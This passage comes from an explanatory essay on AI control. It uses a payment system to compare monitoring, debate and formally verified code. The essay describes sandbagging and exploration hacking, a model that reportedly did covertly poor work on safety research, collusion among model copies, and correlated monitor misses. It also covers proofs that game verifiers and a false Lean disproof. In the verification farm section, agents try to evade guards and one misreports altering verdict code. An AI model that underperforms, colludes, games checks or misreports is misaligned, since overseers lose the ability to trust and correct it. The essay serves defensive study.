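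The same problem affects tests of what a model can do. According to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might underperform in such tests because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or in order to be deployed or face less monitoring. In trusted monitoring, the best reason to trust a monitor is that it is too weak to deceive anyone, so a strong model that did badly on purpose could be chosen as the monitor.

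Developers may not notice when a model withholds effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a model's actions alone often don't reveal whether it performed badly on purpose or lacked the ability. In a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI writes that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Exploration in debate training

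If Alice doesn't try in a debate, the company doesn't get some true answers, but if Bob doesn't try, Alice's false answers can win.

The safety case for debate tries to rule this out through training, but its limit on errors holds only if the models do not deliberately underperform during that training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries at least occasionally. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) explains this for a common method in which the model attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. For example, Bob writes eight critiques of a false answer, and only one objection would convince the judge. If one critique contains that objection, it earns 1, the average is 1/8, and training makes the objection more likely. If none does, all eight earn zero and Bob learns nothing from them.

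Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking as strategically changing what one tries during training to influence the result. Bob could do this without suppressing the objection completely. If he raised it once in a million critiques and training gave him 100,000 opportunities to use it, it would have about a 90% chance of never appearing.

From outside, this looks like success. Rewards stop rising when the debaters have found their best strategies, but they also stop rising when a debater refuses to try a better one. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't explored. If R(π) is the average reward that a debater earns with its present policy π, the developers would have to show that

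R(π′) − R(π) ≤ δ

for some small δ and every policy π′ that the model is able to carry out. The difficulty lies in the word "able", because the evidence must concern behaviour that nobody has seen. Jang and colleagues suggest two signs that a model has an ability it isn't using. It may succeed when someone words the same task differently, or a small change to its weights may make it succeed.

The guarantee would not have to explain why a model failed to explore. Buhl and colleagues consider this an advantage, since nobody would have to define scheming first. Their ideas for obtaining a guarantee include:

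- training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring
- taking the best of many attempts by a trusted model, to estimate how much better the debater ought to be able to do
- training Bob further while Alice's policy stays fixed, and checking whether her reward falls

Each has a weakness against an adversary. A trusted model that is weaker than the debater may never find the debater's best moves. Training Bob further reveals little about Alice if Bob is also holding back, which is a real possibility when both are copies of one model. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need new methods that look inside the model, and they call the lack of a guarantee against withheld effort a major gap in their argument. Such a guarantee would also be of little use without a reliable judge, since debaters can learn to hack an unreliable one.

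### Whether current models underperform deliberately

Much of the early evidence came from models that had been given a reason to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of such research, points out that in one well-known study the researchers instructed the model to answer some questions wrongly. In another, researchers told the model it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. These studies show that models can underperform on purpose, but not that they tend to.

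In November 2026, OpenAI reported a case that did not depend on any such prompt. Its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research without telling them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

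The gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed the attempts in which Astra openly refused or wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points once OpenAI also removed every attempt whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Instructing the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The simplest explanation is that the model treated the tasks as questionable and avoided refusing openly.

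That explanation is plausible and fairly reassuring about the model's aims, but less so about tests that depend on its help. An overcautious model testing a company's defences can make them look stronger than they are, just as a hostile one can. One of the projects Astra held up was meant to measure sabotage by models, and it made no progress for days until the researcher switched models.

Earlier tests had missed the problem. OpenAI's system card, published two months before, reported that UK AISI had found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra. The two results need not conflict, because a model that does too little is harder to recognise than one that does damage, and OpenAI measured the shortfall only by comparing matched tasks. In the same system card, the testing company Apollo Research cautioned that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence, partly because Astra often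 suspected it was being tested.

### Whether training removes it

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to avoid covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across 26 tests, some of which covered deliberate underperformance, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious cases remained. Average behaviour improved greatly, but the results don't establish a limit on what an adversary would do.

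Two studies started with models that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform. Jang and colleagues' models resisted reinforcement learning, in one case for more than 500 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, worked much better because it doesn't depend on what the model tries. On a set of coding tasks, about 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model restored full performance. The company could do the same wherever it can recognise good solutions, but it may not have good solutions for the hardest tasks.

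In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues tested whether training can stop a model from underperforming when its supervisor can't reliably tell good work from bad. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed, because the model learned to fool the supervisor. Training the model to imitate a weaker model's answers before reinforcement learning broke its pattern of underperforming, and reinforcement learning could then build on the correct answers it had begun to try. According to The Decoder's report on the study, the combination recovered 88% to 99% of the model's ability.

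Training recovered far less of the lost performance when the model could tell training from deployment. With the weakest supervisor, the recovered share fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The tasks were short, and underperformance that researchers train into a model may be easier to remove than a tendency the model develops by itself.

If the mathematics results carried over to the 100 functions, a model able to prove 90 would prove about 79 when it couldn't recognise training and 32 when it could. With the fallback, the company would have 88 functions in the first case and 59 in the second, all of them correct. In a debate, however, a Bob who tried hard in training and held back afterwards would let false answers through.

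## Collusion among models and shared failures among proof checkers

Bob may also hold back because he and Alice want the same outcome. If both would like the payment company to accept a false answer, Alice can argue for it while Bob objects to something trivial. This is collusion, in which models coordinate against the overseer who set them to check or oppose each other. Correlated error can also let a false answer through without coordination. Two honest models that learned from the same textbooks may share a mistaken belief, so neither will object to it.

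The company can estimate correlated error by planting faults and counting how often both models miss the same one. This method can't measure collusion, because colluding models might report any fault they suspect is planted, which would make their errors look almost independent.

### Provers who cannot communicate

Theorists have dealt with collusion since 1988 in multi-prover interactive proofs, where a verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate during the process, much as detectives question suspects separately.

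Suppose the company has four maintenance jobs that all lock the same database, so no two can run in the same time slot, and only three slots are free. Two untrusted models claim to have a timetable that works. In each round, the company asks each model for the slot of one job. Half the time it asks both about the same job, and their answers must match. Otherwise it asks about two different jobs, and their answers must differ. (Anyone can see that four jobs don't fit into three slots, but the same test also works, with more rounds, for timetables too long to read.)

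If the models can't communicate, neither can base its answer on which job the other has to place. Their best strategy is to answer from a shared timetable, and every timetable puts at least two of the four jobs in the same slot. The company therefore has at least a 1/12 chance of catching them in each round, and a 99% chance over 53 rounds. If the models can communicate, the second can use the first one's question and answer to give a reply that always fits, so the company never catches them.

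A verifier with one prover can settle every question in PSPACE. With two provers that can't communicate, it can also settle questions whose certificates are exponentially long. If the provers can talk freely, they act as a single prover, and the verifier loses this extra power.

The provers must not communicate once questioning starts, but the 1/12 bound holds whatever plan they agree on beforehand. Two copies of one model could therefore take this test without weakening it, even if their shared weights amount to a plan made in advance.

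### Copies that need no messages

Untrusted monitoring lacks this protection because the monitor has to see the whole change it reviews. Copies of one model may coordinate without sending any message that the company could intercept. Two people who lose each other in a strange city may manage to meet by both going to the main station, and copies of one model can predict each other far better than two people can. If the copies share an aim that the company doesn't, the monitor may recognise what a harmful change is for and approve it.

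This kind of collusion requires a shared aim. A model that cares only about doing its current task well has no reason to protect a copy's sabotage, but the company can't establish that its model has no other aims.

### What a zero-sum reward achieves

Debaters read each other's statements, so debate relies on their opposed interests, rather than on keeping them apart, to prevent collusion. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Because the rewards add up to zero, the debaters can't both profit by trading favours. If one debater loses on purpose today and the other does so tomorrow, each ends with zero.

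Monitoring does not automatically have this property. If the company rewards a model for every change it gets accepted, and penalises the monitor for false alarms but not for what it misses, both score best when the monitor never flags anything.

The zero-sum reward discourages collusion only if the debaters care about it. Let w be the value that Bob places on one unit of reward, and G the value to him of the company accepting Alice's false answer. Exposing her brings him w, and losing on purpose brings him G − w. He does better to expose her only if

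2w > G

If Bob is indifferent to the reward, w is zero and any benefit from the false answer is enough. The same is true if he values Alice's reward as much as his own, because their rewards sum to zero whoever wins. The company can choose the size of the reward, but not how much Bob values it.

The company can make collusion harder by getting Bob from a different developer, so that he is less likely to share Alice's aims or predict what she will do. It can also stop the models from exchanging anything except the work under review, plant faults, and reward each model for exposing the other. None of these steps rules out collusion, but replacing Bob with an ordinary program does, where the protocol allows it.

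### Two monitors that miss the same changes

Honest monitors can still fail together. Suppose each of two monitors misses a fraction p of bad changes, and the company stops any change that either one flags. Let φ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same changes. The probability that both miss a bad change is

p² + φp(1 − p)

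If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, both will miss the same change 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. For a harmful change that could cost $100 million, the correlation adds $4.5 million to the expected loss per attempt.

Adding monitors may not solve this. The same figures would result if about 5.3% of bad changes fooled every available monitor and each monitor independently missed 5% of the rest. A third monitor would then reduce the joint miss rate only from 5.5% to 5.3%, and seven more would barely change it. If all misses were independent, three monitors with the same individual miss rates would jointly miss only 0.1%.

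Correlation between the misses of good monitors is also hard to detect. If two monitors each miss 1% of bad changes, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses makes joint misses about fifty times as common as they would be under independence. Yet a test with 100 planted bad changes would have a 60% chance of showing no joint miss. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

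### The 1986 test of independent programs

That assumption was the basis of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output wins. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests.

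Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

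One shared mistake concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

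The experiment covered one small program, and the paper concludes only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

### How often language models fail together

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 tests. If these programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

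Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. A vote removes failures that occur in only one program but leaves those that a majority shares. Voting is therefore useful if inputs arrive at random, but an adversary who knew one of those 419 inputs could make the trio fail every time.

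In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. The payment company would probably gain little from running one model under five different prompts.

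Models share mistakes outside programming too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This is a problem for monitoring, because a company would want accurate models as monitors. Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

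Random choice understates how often models would agree by chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They judged how similar two models were by compressing their answers together and measuring how much the shared patterns shortened the result. The most similar of their 703 pairs of models scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Comparing only the meaning of the answers did not help predict agreement, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

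A company could therefore reduce shared errors by choosing models that differ in the right way, but these results don't suggest that it could eliminate them. It also can't rely on the models' confidence to spot the errors that remain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models were fairly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

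### A false disproof that passed two checkers

Proof checkers have no motives, so they cannot collude. But two kernels can share a bug, and one proof can exploit a different bug in each. The second problem became known in July 2026 through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

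On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders for missing steps, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Joachim Breitner reviewed the developers' quick fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean was released, dated the same day.

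The developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel omitted a check on one part of a definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted another, and its old version accepted the part that the official kernel never inspected. Lean's logic was not at fault.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Anyone who had kept nanoda up to date should have caught the false proof. The Lean (2026) release note therefore urges users who may receive malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean, and promises investment in more independent kernels and checkers.

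Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. If the model had read the report, installing updates promptly might be enough to protect the payment company. But if it found both bugs itself, a similar model might find new ones in the latest versions.

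Kumar does not seem to have meant to deceive anyone for long. A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a cheeky part of launching his company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker he co-wrote. According to the comment, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could discover the cheat.

### Accidents and adversaries

Different kernels are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times argued, and these two did not. Yet one false proof fooled them both.

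Running several kernels protects well against accidental errors. Suppose each of two kernels has a bug that affects one honest proof in a million, and the bugs are unrelated. One honest proof in a trillion would then trigger both bugs. A company that checked 10,000 proofs a month would see such a proof about once every eight million years.

An adversary searches for a proof that fools both kernels rather than picking proofs at random, so the rarity of such proofs among honest ones does not protect the company. If F₁ and F₂ are again the sets of false proofs that the two kernels accept, an honest mistake fools both kernels only if it lands in F₁ ∩ F₂ by chance, while an adversary needs to find only one member of that intersection.

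A second kernel still makes the search harder, because the adversary must find a bug in each kernel and exploit both in one proof. If each kernel independently had a usable bug 10% of the time, both would have one only 1% of the time. Given the faults of 2026, 10% may be too low. A model that is good at finding bugs in one kernel can also search the others.

How much a new kernel adds depends on how it was written. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported the relevant code from that kernel. The Lean project now runs at least a dozen kernels on the same difficult cases, including the case described in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, but any kernels that reuse another's code may also share its bugs. A different method of checking may add more than another kernel of the same kind. Breitner has begun a project that translates Lean's most complicated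 definitions into simpler ones, so that a verified kernel for a simpler logic could check the translation.

If the second checker is proved to accept no false proofs, F₂ is empty, and so is F₁ ∩ F₂, however many bugs the first kernel has. The Collatz bug shows why that correctness proof has to be complete. Lean4lean's did not yet fully cover the kind of definition in which the bug lay. Even a complete proof shows only that the checker meets its specification, which could itself be wrong. Philipp pairs verified checkers so that a false certificate must fool both, but their correctness proofs rest on the same specification, so a mistake there could affect both checkers.

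## Verified code from untrusted models, with monitoring for the rest

A proof checker cannot enforce requirements that the specification leaves out, and no specification for a payment system will include every requirement. The company can still combine the schemes by demanding proofs of whatever it can state about the transfer function and using restrictions, review and monitoring for the rest.

### Specifying the transfer function

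The engineers begin with three rules. Let b(x) be the balance of account x before a transfer and b′(x) its balance afterwards.

1. **Conservation:** the sum of b′(x) over all accounts equals the sum of b(x).
2. **No negative balances:** b′(x) ≥ 0 for every account x.
3. **Authorised debits:** if b′(x) < b(x), the function has received an unused approval, signed with x's key, for exactly the difference.

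These rules sound complete, but they allow theft. If Alice approves a payment of $100 to Bob, the function could take her $100 and credit it to an accomplice. The total stays the same, no balance is negative, and Alice did approve the debit. The engineers therefore add a fourth rule, which ties the final balances they specified earlier to the approval:

4. **Exact effect:** if the approval is valid and unused and the payer's balance covers the amount n, the payer loses n, the receiver named in the approval gains n, no other balance changes, and the function marks the approval as used. Otherwise nothing changes.

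This rule also contains a mistake. If Alice sends $30 to herself, her balance must both fall and rise by $30, which no function can achieve. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can build verified software, lets agents report such errors by proving that no program can meet the specification. The company can accept such a report from an untrusted model because a kernel checks the proof. The engineers then add the condition that payer and receiver differ.

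Rule 4 now implies the other three, provided no balance was negative beforehand. The short rules are still useful for testing it. If an engineer had forgotten to write "no other balance changes", nobody could have proved conservation from rule 4.

The model's code checks the approval, the two accounts and the balance. If any check fails, it changes nothing. Otherwise it subtracts n from the payer's balance A, adds n to the receiver's balance B and marks the approval as used. The proof has the same two cases. It must also show that B + n fits into 64 bits. This holds if all the money in the system adds up to less than 2⁶⁴, because n ≤ A, so B + n is at most A + B, which is at most that total.

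The result for a single transfer extends to years of transfers, because balances that start out non-negative stay non-negative if every transfer keeps them so. This holds only if every other function that changes balances, such as refunds and fees, also keeps them non-negative.

### What the proof leaves open

Once the kernels have accepted the proof, the engineers list what it doesn't cover and choose a measure for each item:

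| What the proof leaves open | What the company does | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| How long a transfer takes | Restriction: the server confirms every transfer exactly 50 milliseconds after the request | Transfers finishing within 50 milliseconds |
| What the function logs or sends | Restriction: the function can only return new balances, and cannot reach log files or the network | The sandbox |
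| Memory and processor use | Restriction: the server cancels any transfer that exceeds fixed limits | The operating system |
| Two transfers at the same moment | Restriction: the database carries out transfers one at a time | The database software |
| Programs that call the function | Review: engineers read every change to them | The engineers' skill and attention |
| Stolen keys and tricked customers | Monitoring: a monitor flags unusual payments | The monitor's catch rate |

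Restrictions come first because they work regardless of what code the model has written. For example, a fixed reply time prevents anyone from inferring the receiver's balance from how long the confirmation takes, even if nobody notices the leak in the code.

Verified code often uses too much time or memory. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write verified programs for competition problems, and ran 127 of them on the original tests. Of these, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from translating the programs into Python, but the specifications also did not cover speed. Ye and colleagues likewise found agents replacing efficient algorithms with simpler, slower ones that were easier to prove correct. An untrusted model could deliberately slow down a payment system this way and still provide a valid proof.

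### How well models write verified code

Models now do very well on small verification tasks. Breen and colleagues' system filled in the missing proof hints for 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a standard test for the Dafny language. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose Anthropic model with no extra training to prove or refute all 189 tasks in a Lean test.

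They then built a harder test by translating real Rust programs into Lean. Their system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. Some of the others may be false, since the test deliberately includes such statements. Much of the added difficulty came from details such as overflow and type conversions, which also arise in a payment function.

Long chains of reasoning are harder still. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) took finished proofs about Rust programs, written for the verifier Verus, and removed more and more of the supporting lemmas. Each step made a new level, and at the last level the model had to prove the main result with no lemmas. With $5 per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished the last level for 52 of 60 results. Yet it could reliably solve only 35% of all levels, because the eight results it failed on were the longest. One of these, about software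 that manages clusters of computers, had 894 levels, and the model reliably got as far as level 23.

Whole programs show the same pattern. The best agent in Ye and colleagues' test, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 software projects. One of the others was a piggy-bank contract for a blockchain. Every agent proved the same 17 of its 23 rules, all about single calls, such as that inserting a negative amount fails. None proved the six rules about every state the contract could reach, including one about its balance. The company could probably get a proof for its transfer function today, but a proof for the entire payment system would be much harder. (GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model.)

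Human help extends what models can do. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) supervised Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 37 complex algorithms and obtained many of the proofs within hours or a few days. The agent in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) worked without expert help and proved all 217 lemmas it was given about the safety of Rust's standard libraries.

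Specifications remain the weaker part. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems in Python projects. About a quarter of its fixes that passed every test were still flawed. The model solved 85.0% of the problems unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specifications, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of the rejected ones covered only part of the required behaviour. The company's engineers therefore have good reason to write the four rules themselves, even if the model is honest.

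### Proofs that assume their conclusion

A high success rate may mean very little if the verifier had few requirements to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran another group's method with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a proof that referred to anything defined in the specification. Almost 95% stated no required result, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The 1.9% understates how many proofs were meaningful, because a program can state a sound requirement directly without using the specification's definitions. In a second method, where every proof referred to the specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

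A model can also tell the verifier to assume what it should prove. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such assumptions, and lemmas that rest on unverified functions, can hide a weakened specification while Verus still reports success.

Benchmarks guard against this mainly by comparing each submission with the original. Silva and colleagues' checker rejects a submission if it changes any byte of the running code, changes any requirement, or relies on an unproved assumption. Wesselink and colleagues lock the approved requirements and every definition they depend on, because someone could weaken the definition of "valid approval" without changing the rule that uses it.

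Ye and colleagues' grader has three layers of checks. The first copies only the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh version of the project, which undoes any change elsewhere. The second rejects proofs that depend on axioms outside a short list, which stopped 368 results. Most of those relied on running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step, so some of the rejected claims were true. The third looks for definitions that make a proof about something other than what the program does. One agent had proved its theorems about a function defined as the correct answer, while a different function computed the program's output. That output matched the reference program's on all 20,440 generated test cases, so testing would not have exposed the substitution.

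Developers can build similar rules into training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave complete proofs a score between 2 and 3 and honest partial proofs between 0 and 1. A proof of an altered specification scored below zero, and one that assumed its conclusion scored −2 or less, which was worse than submitting nothing. With this training, models successfully wrote both code and proof for 93.5% of new DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%. But the penalties cover only tricks that the audit recognises, and training would reward any that the audit missed.

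In early runs, Silva and colleagues' agents sometimes downloaded the original proofs, so the researchers cut off the agents' internet access. This guard matters for benchmarks, because a copied proof is little evidence of a model's skill, but not for the company, because a copied proof protects a payment system just as well as a new one.

### A farm where agents write all the code and proofs

Dafny and Verus also require trust in a solver called z3. Both turn a program and its specification into logical queries and accept the program if z3 reports that no violation exists. Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3, and rewarding a model for passing the verifier would also reward it for finding more.

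In November 2026, Philipp described a "verification farm" designed to remove z3 from the trusted computing base. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all its code and proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the code or proofs. The design assumes that any agent may act like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict.

The farm's main products are checkers for solvers' certificates. The agents build one in four stages:

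1. They write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle and prove that a checker meeting it accepts no false certificate. Isabelle then generates a slow reference checker.
2. The person reviews whether the specification says what was intended, while other agents search for counterexamples. The specification is then frozen, and software refuses any change to it by the agents that implement it. An agent that finds it unworkable can report the conflict, with evidence, but cannot edit the specification.
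3. Separate agents write a fast checker in Rust and verify it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. Another agent rebuilds everything from scratch and reruns the tests, because evidence that an agent produces about its own work doesn't count.

Most certificate formats therefore have two checkers. The exception is the format for fixed-width and floating-point numbers, which has one.

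Moon and Varshney protect specifications at an earlier stage. They hide the code from the model that writes the safety property, so the model can't simply describe what the code already does. In one comparison where the model could see the code, it left a field unused, which made a safety rule trivially true, and all three automatic checks still passed.

Every result from the farm comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything the result still depends on and why, including each unproved assumption, each program that reads input, and each piece of code that prints a verdict. A tool compares the unproved assumptions in the code with those in the manifest and rejects the result if they differ. Reviewers can use the manifest to see where to look. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their copies come to about 5,100 lines.

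Verus had relied on z3 to verify the fast checkers, so their verification depended on z3's answers being correct. Philipp extended z3 to write a certificate for each answer and ran the farm's checkers on the results. They certified all 3,726 queries, which came from the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and the single checker for fixed-width and floating-point numbers accepted the other 16. This isn't circular, because the Isabelle checkers depend on neither Verus nor z3. Another program confirmed that Verus had correctly translated its last intermediate form into queries. All this took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had needed.

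The farm also checks answer-set programming, which states search problems as rules and can be used to determine whether any attack on a security protocol exists. Both of its checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. The results don't show how much of other people's code the method would cover, because the 20 programs behind the z3 queries were all the farm's own or Philipp's examples.

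### Defects in solvers and checkers

The work exposed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read 010 as 8 and accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution. The solver clasp could report that a problem had no solution when it had two, or call an answer optimal when a better one existed. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November, and within three days the developers of clasp and z3 had fixed several.

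The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, and then gave a valid proof about the wrong problem. One of the farm's checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it had received only the solver's version of the problem. A checker has to read the original problem, just as Necula and Lee's operating system worked out the verification condition from the code it was about to run.

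Much still had to be trusted, including Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that first translates Rust, and the specifications. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in that part of Verus, though the farm's checkers don't use the affected features. No person had read the programs that parse the input. The last step, printing the verdict, also needed protection. Verus had accepted an altered checker that printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the correctness proof didn't cover printing.

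### Attacks on the farm's safeguards

Philipp then tested the farm by planting defects. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the translation check stopped all 39 attacks on it. But the ordinary tools that enforce the farm's rules let through 14 of 17 planted defects.

Philipp traced these failures to six gaps. Three were guards that covered too little. One blocked only some kinds of edits to frozen specifications, and two failed to catch some forbidden shortcuts in proofs. The other three were missing checks. Nothing rejected tests that could never fail, required the translation check to be run, or prevented changes to the trusted code that prints the verdict.

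After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect, but the repairs had been written for those same defects. The tools also still run under the agents' user account, so an agent might be able to disable them. One agent did try to get around a guard during a legitimate clean-up, and a separate permission system stopped it. Another agent, which Philipp had asked to play the attacker, changed the code that prints verdicts and reported that it had created nothing.

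A verified checker is backed by a theorem about every possible certificate, whereas the process tools are backed only by a list of cases that somebody thought of. This difference is plausible evidence that an adversary would look first at the process tools.

### A backdoor that the specification permits

One attack needs no gap in any tool. The specification for the farm's simplest checker says only that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution:

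accepts ⇒ no solution

A checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject certain valid certificates would still satisfy the theorem, which covers only accepted certificates. A checker that secretly copies its input elsewhere would too, since the theorem doesn't mention other outputs. Philipp did not build either backdoor, but both conclusions follow from the theorem's wording.

The company's first three rules had the same weakness. A transfer function could conserve money, keep balances non-negative and make only authorised debits, yet still refuse all payments to one of the company's competitors after a certain date. Rule 4 closes that backdoor by requiring valid transfers to go through. It can't stop the function from copying balances elsewhere, so the company gives the function no access to logs or the network. Only someone reading the specification can discover that such a rule or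 restriction is needed.

### When the combination is worth having

Let L₁ be the most the company could lose if the function broke a rule it has proved, and L₂ the most it could lose through anything the proof leaves open. Let g be the chance that the model can get a false proof past the gate, and r again the catch rate of monitoring and audits. If the model chooses the more damaging route, and the monitor covers only what the proof leaves open, the company's expected loss per attempt is:

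| Scheme | Expected loss | With L₁ = $100 million, L₂ = $200,000, r = 0.6 and g = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Control alone | (1 − r) × the larger of L₁ and L₂ | $40 million |
| Proof gate alone | The larger of gL₁ and L₂ | $200,000 |
| Both | The larger of gL₁ and (1 − r)L₂ | $80,000 |

The combination is better than either part alone because the gate handles the rare, enormous loss and the monitor handles smaller losses that nobody could specify. Nobody knows the value of g. If g were 1%, the gate would be the weaker part, with an expected loss of $1 million, and the company would gain more from another verified kernel than from a better monitor.

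The benefit disappears if L₂ is as large as L₁. Suppose the untrusted model also maintains a program that holds the company's bank key, and only the monitor reviews that program. The model can then try to steal $100 million through that program instead of the transfer function. The expected loss is $40 million again, the same as without a proof, because the company still relies on a monitor that might collude, withhold effort or miss one kind of sabotage every time. The company could avoid this by keeping the key in a small verified program that pays only when it receives a valid approval.

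Exceptions to the gate have the same effect. If engineers may install an unproved function in an emergency once the monitor approves it, the model can withhold the proof and wait for an emergency. The function's safety then depends on the monitor. A safer exception would be to revert to the last function that passed the gate.

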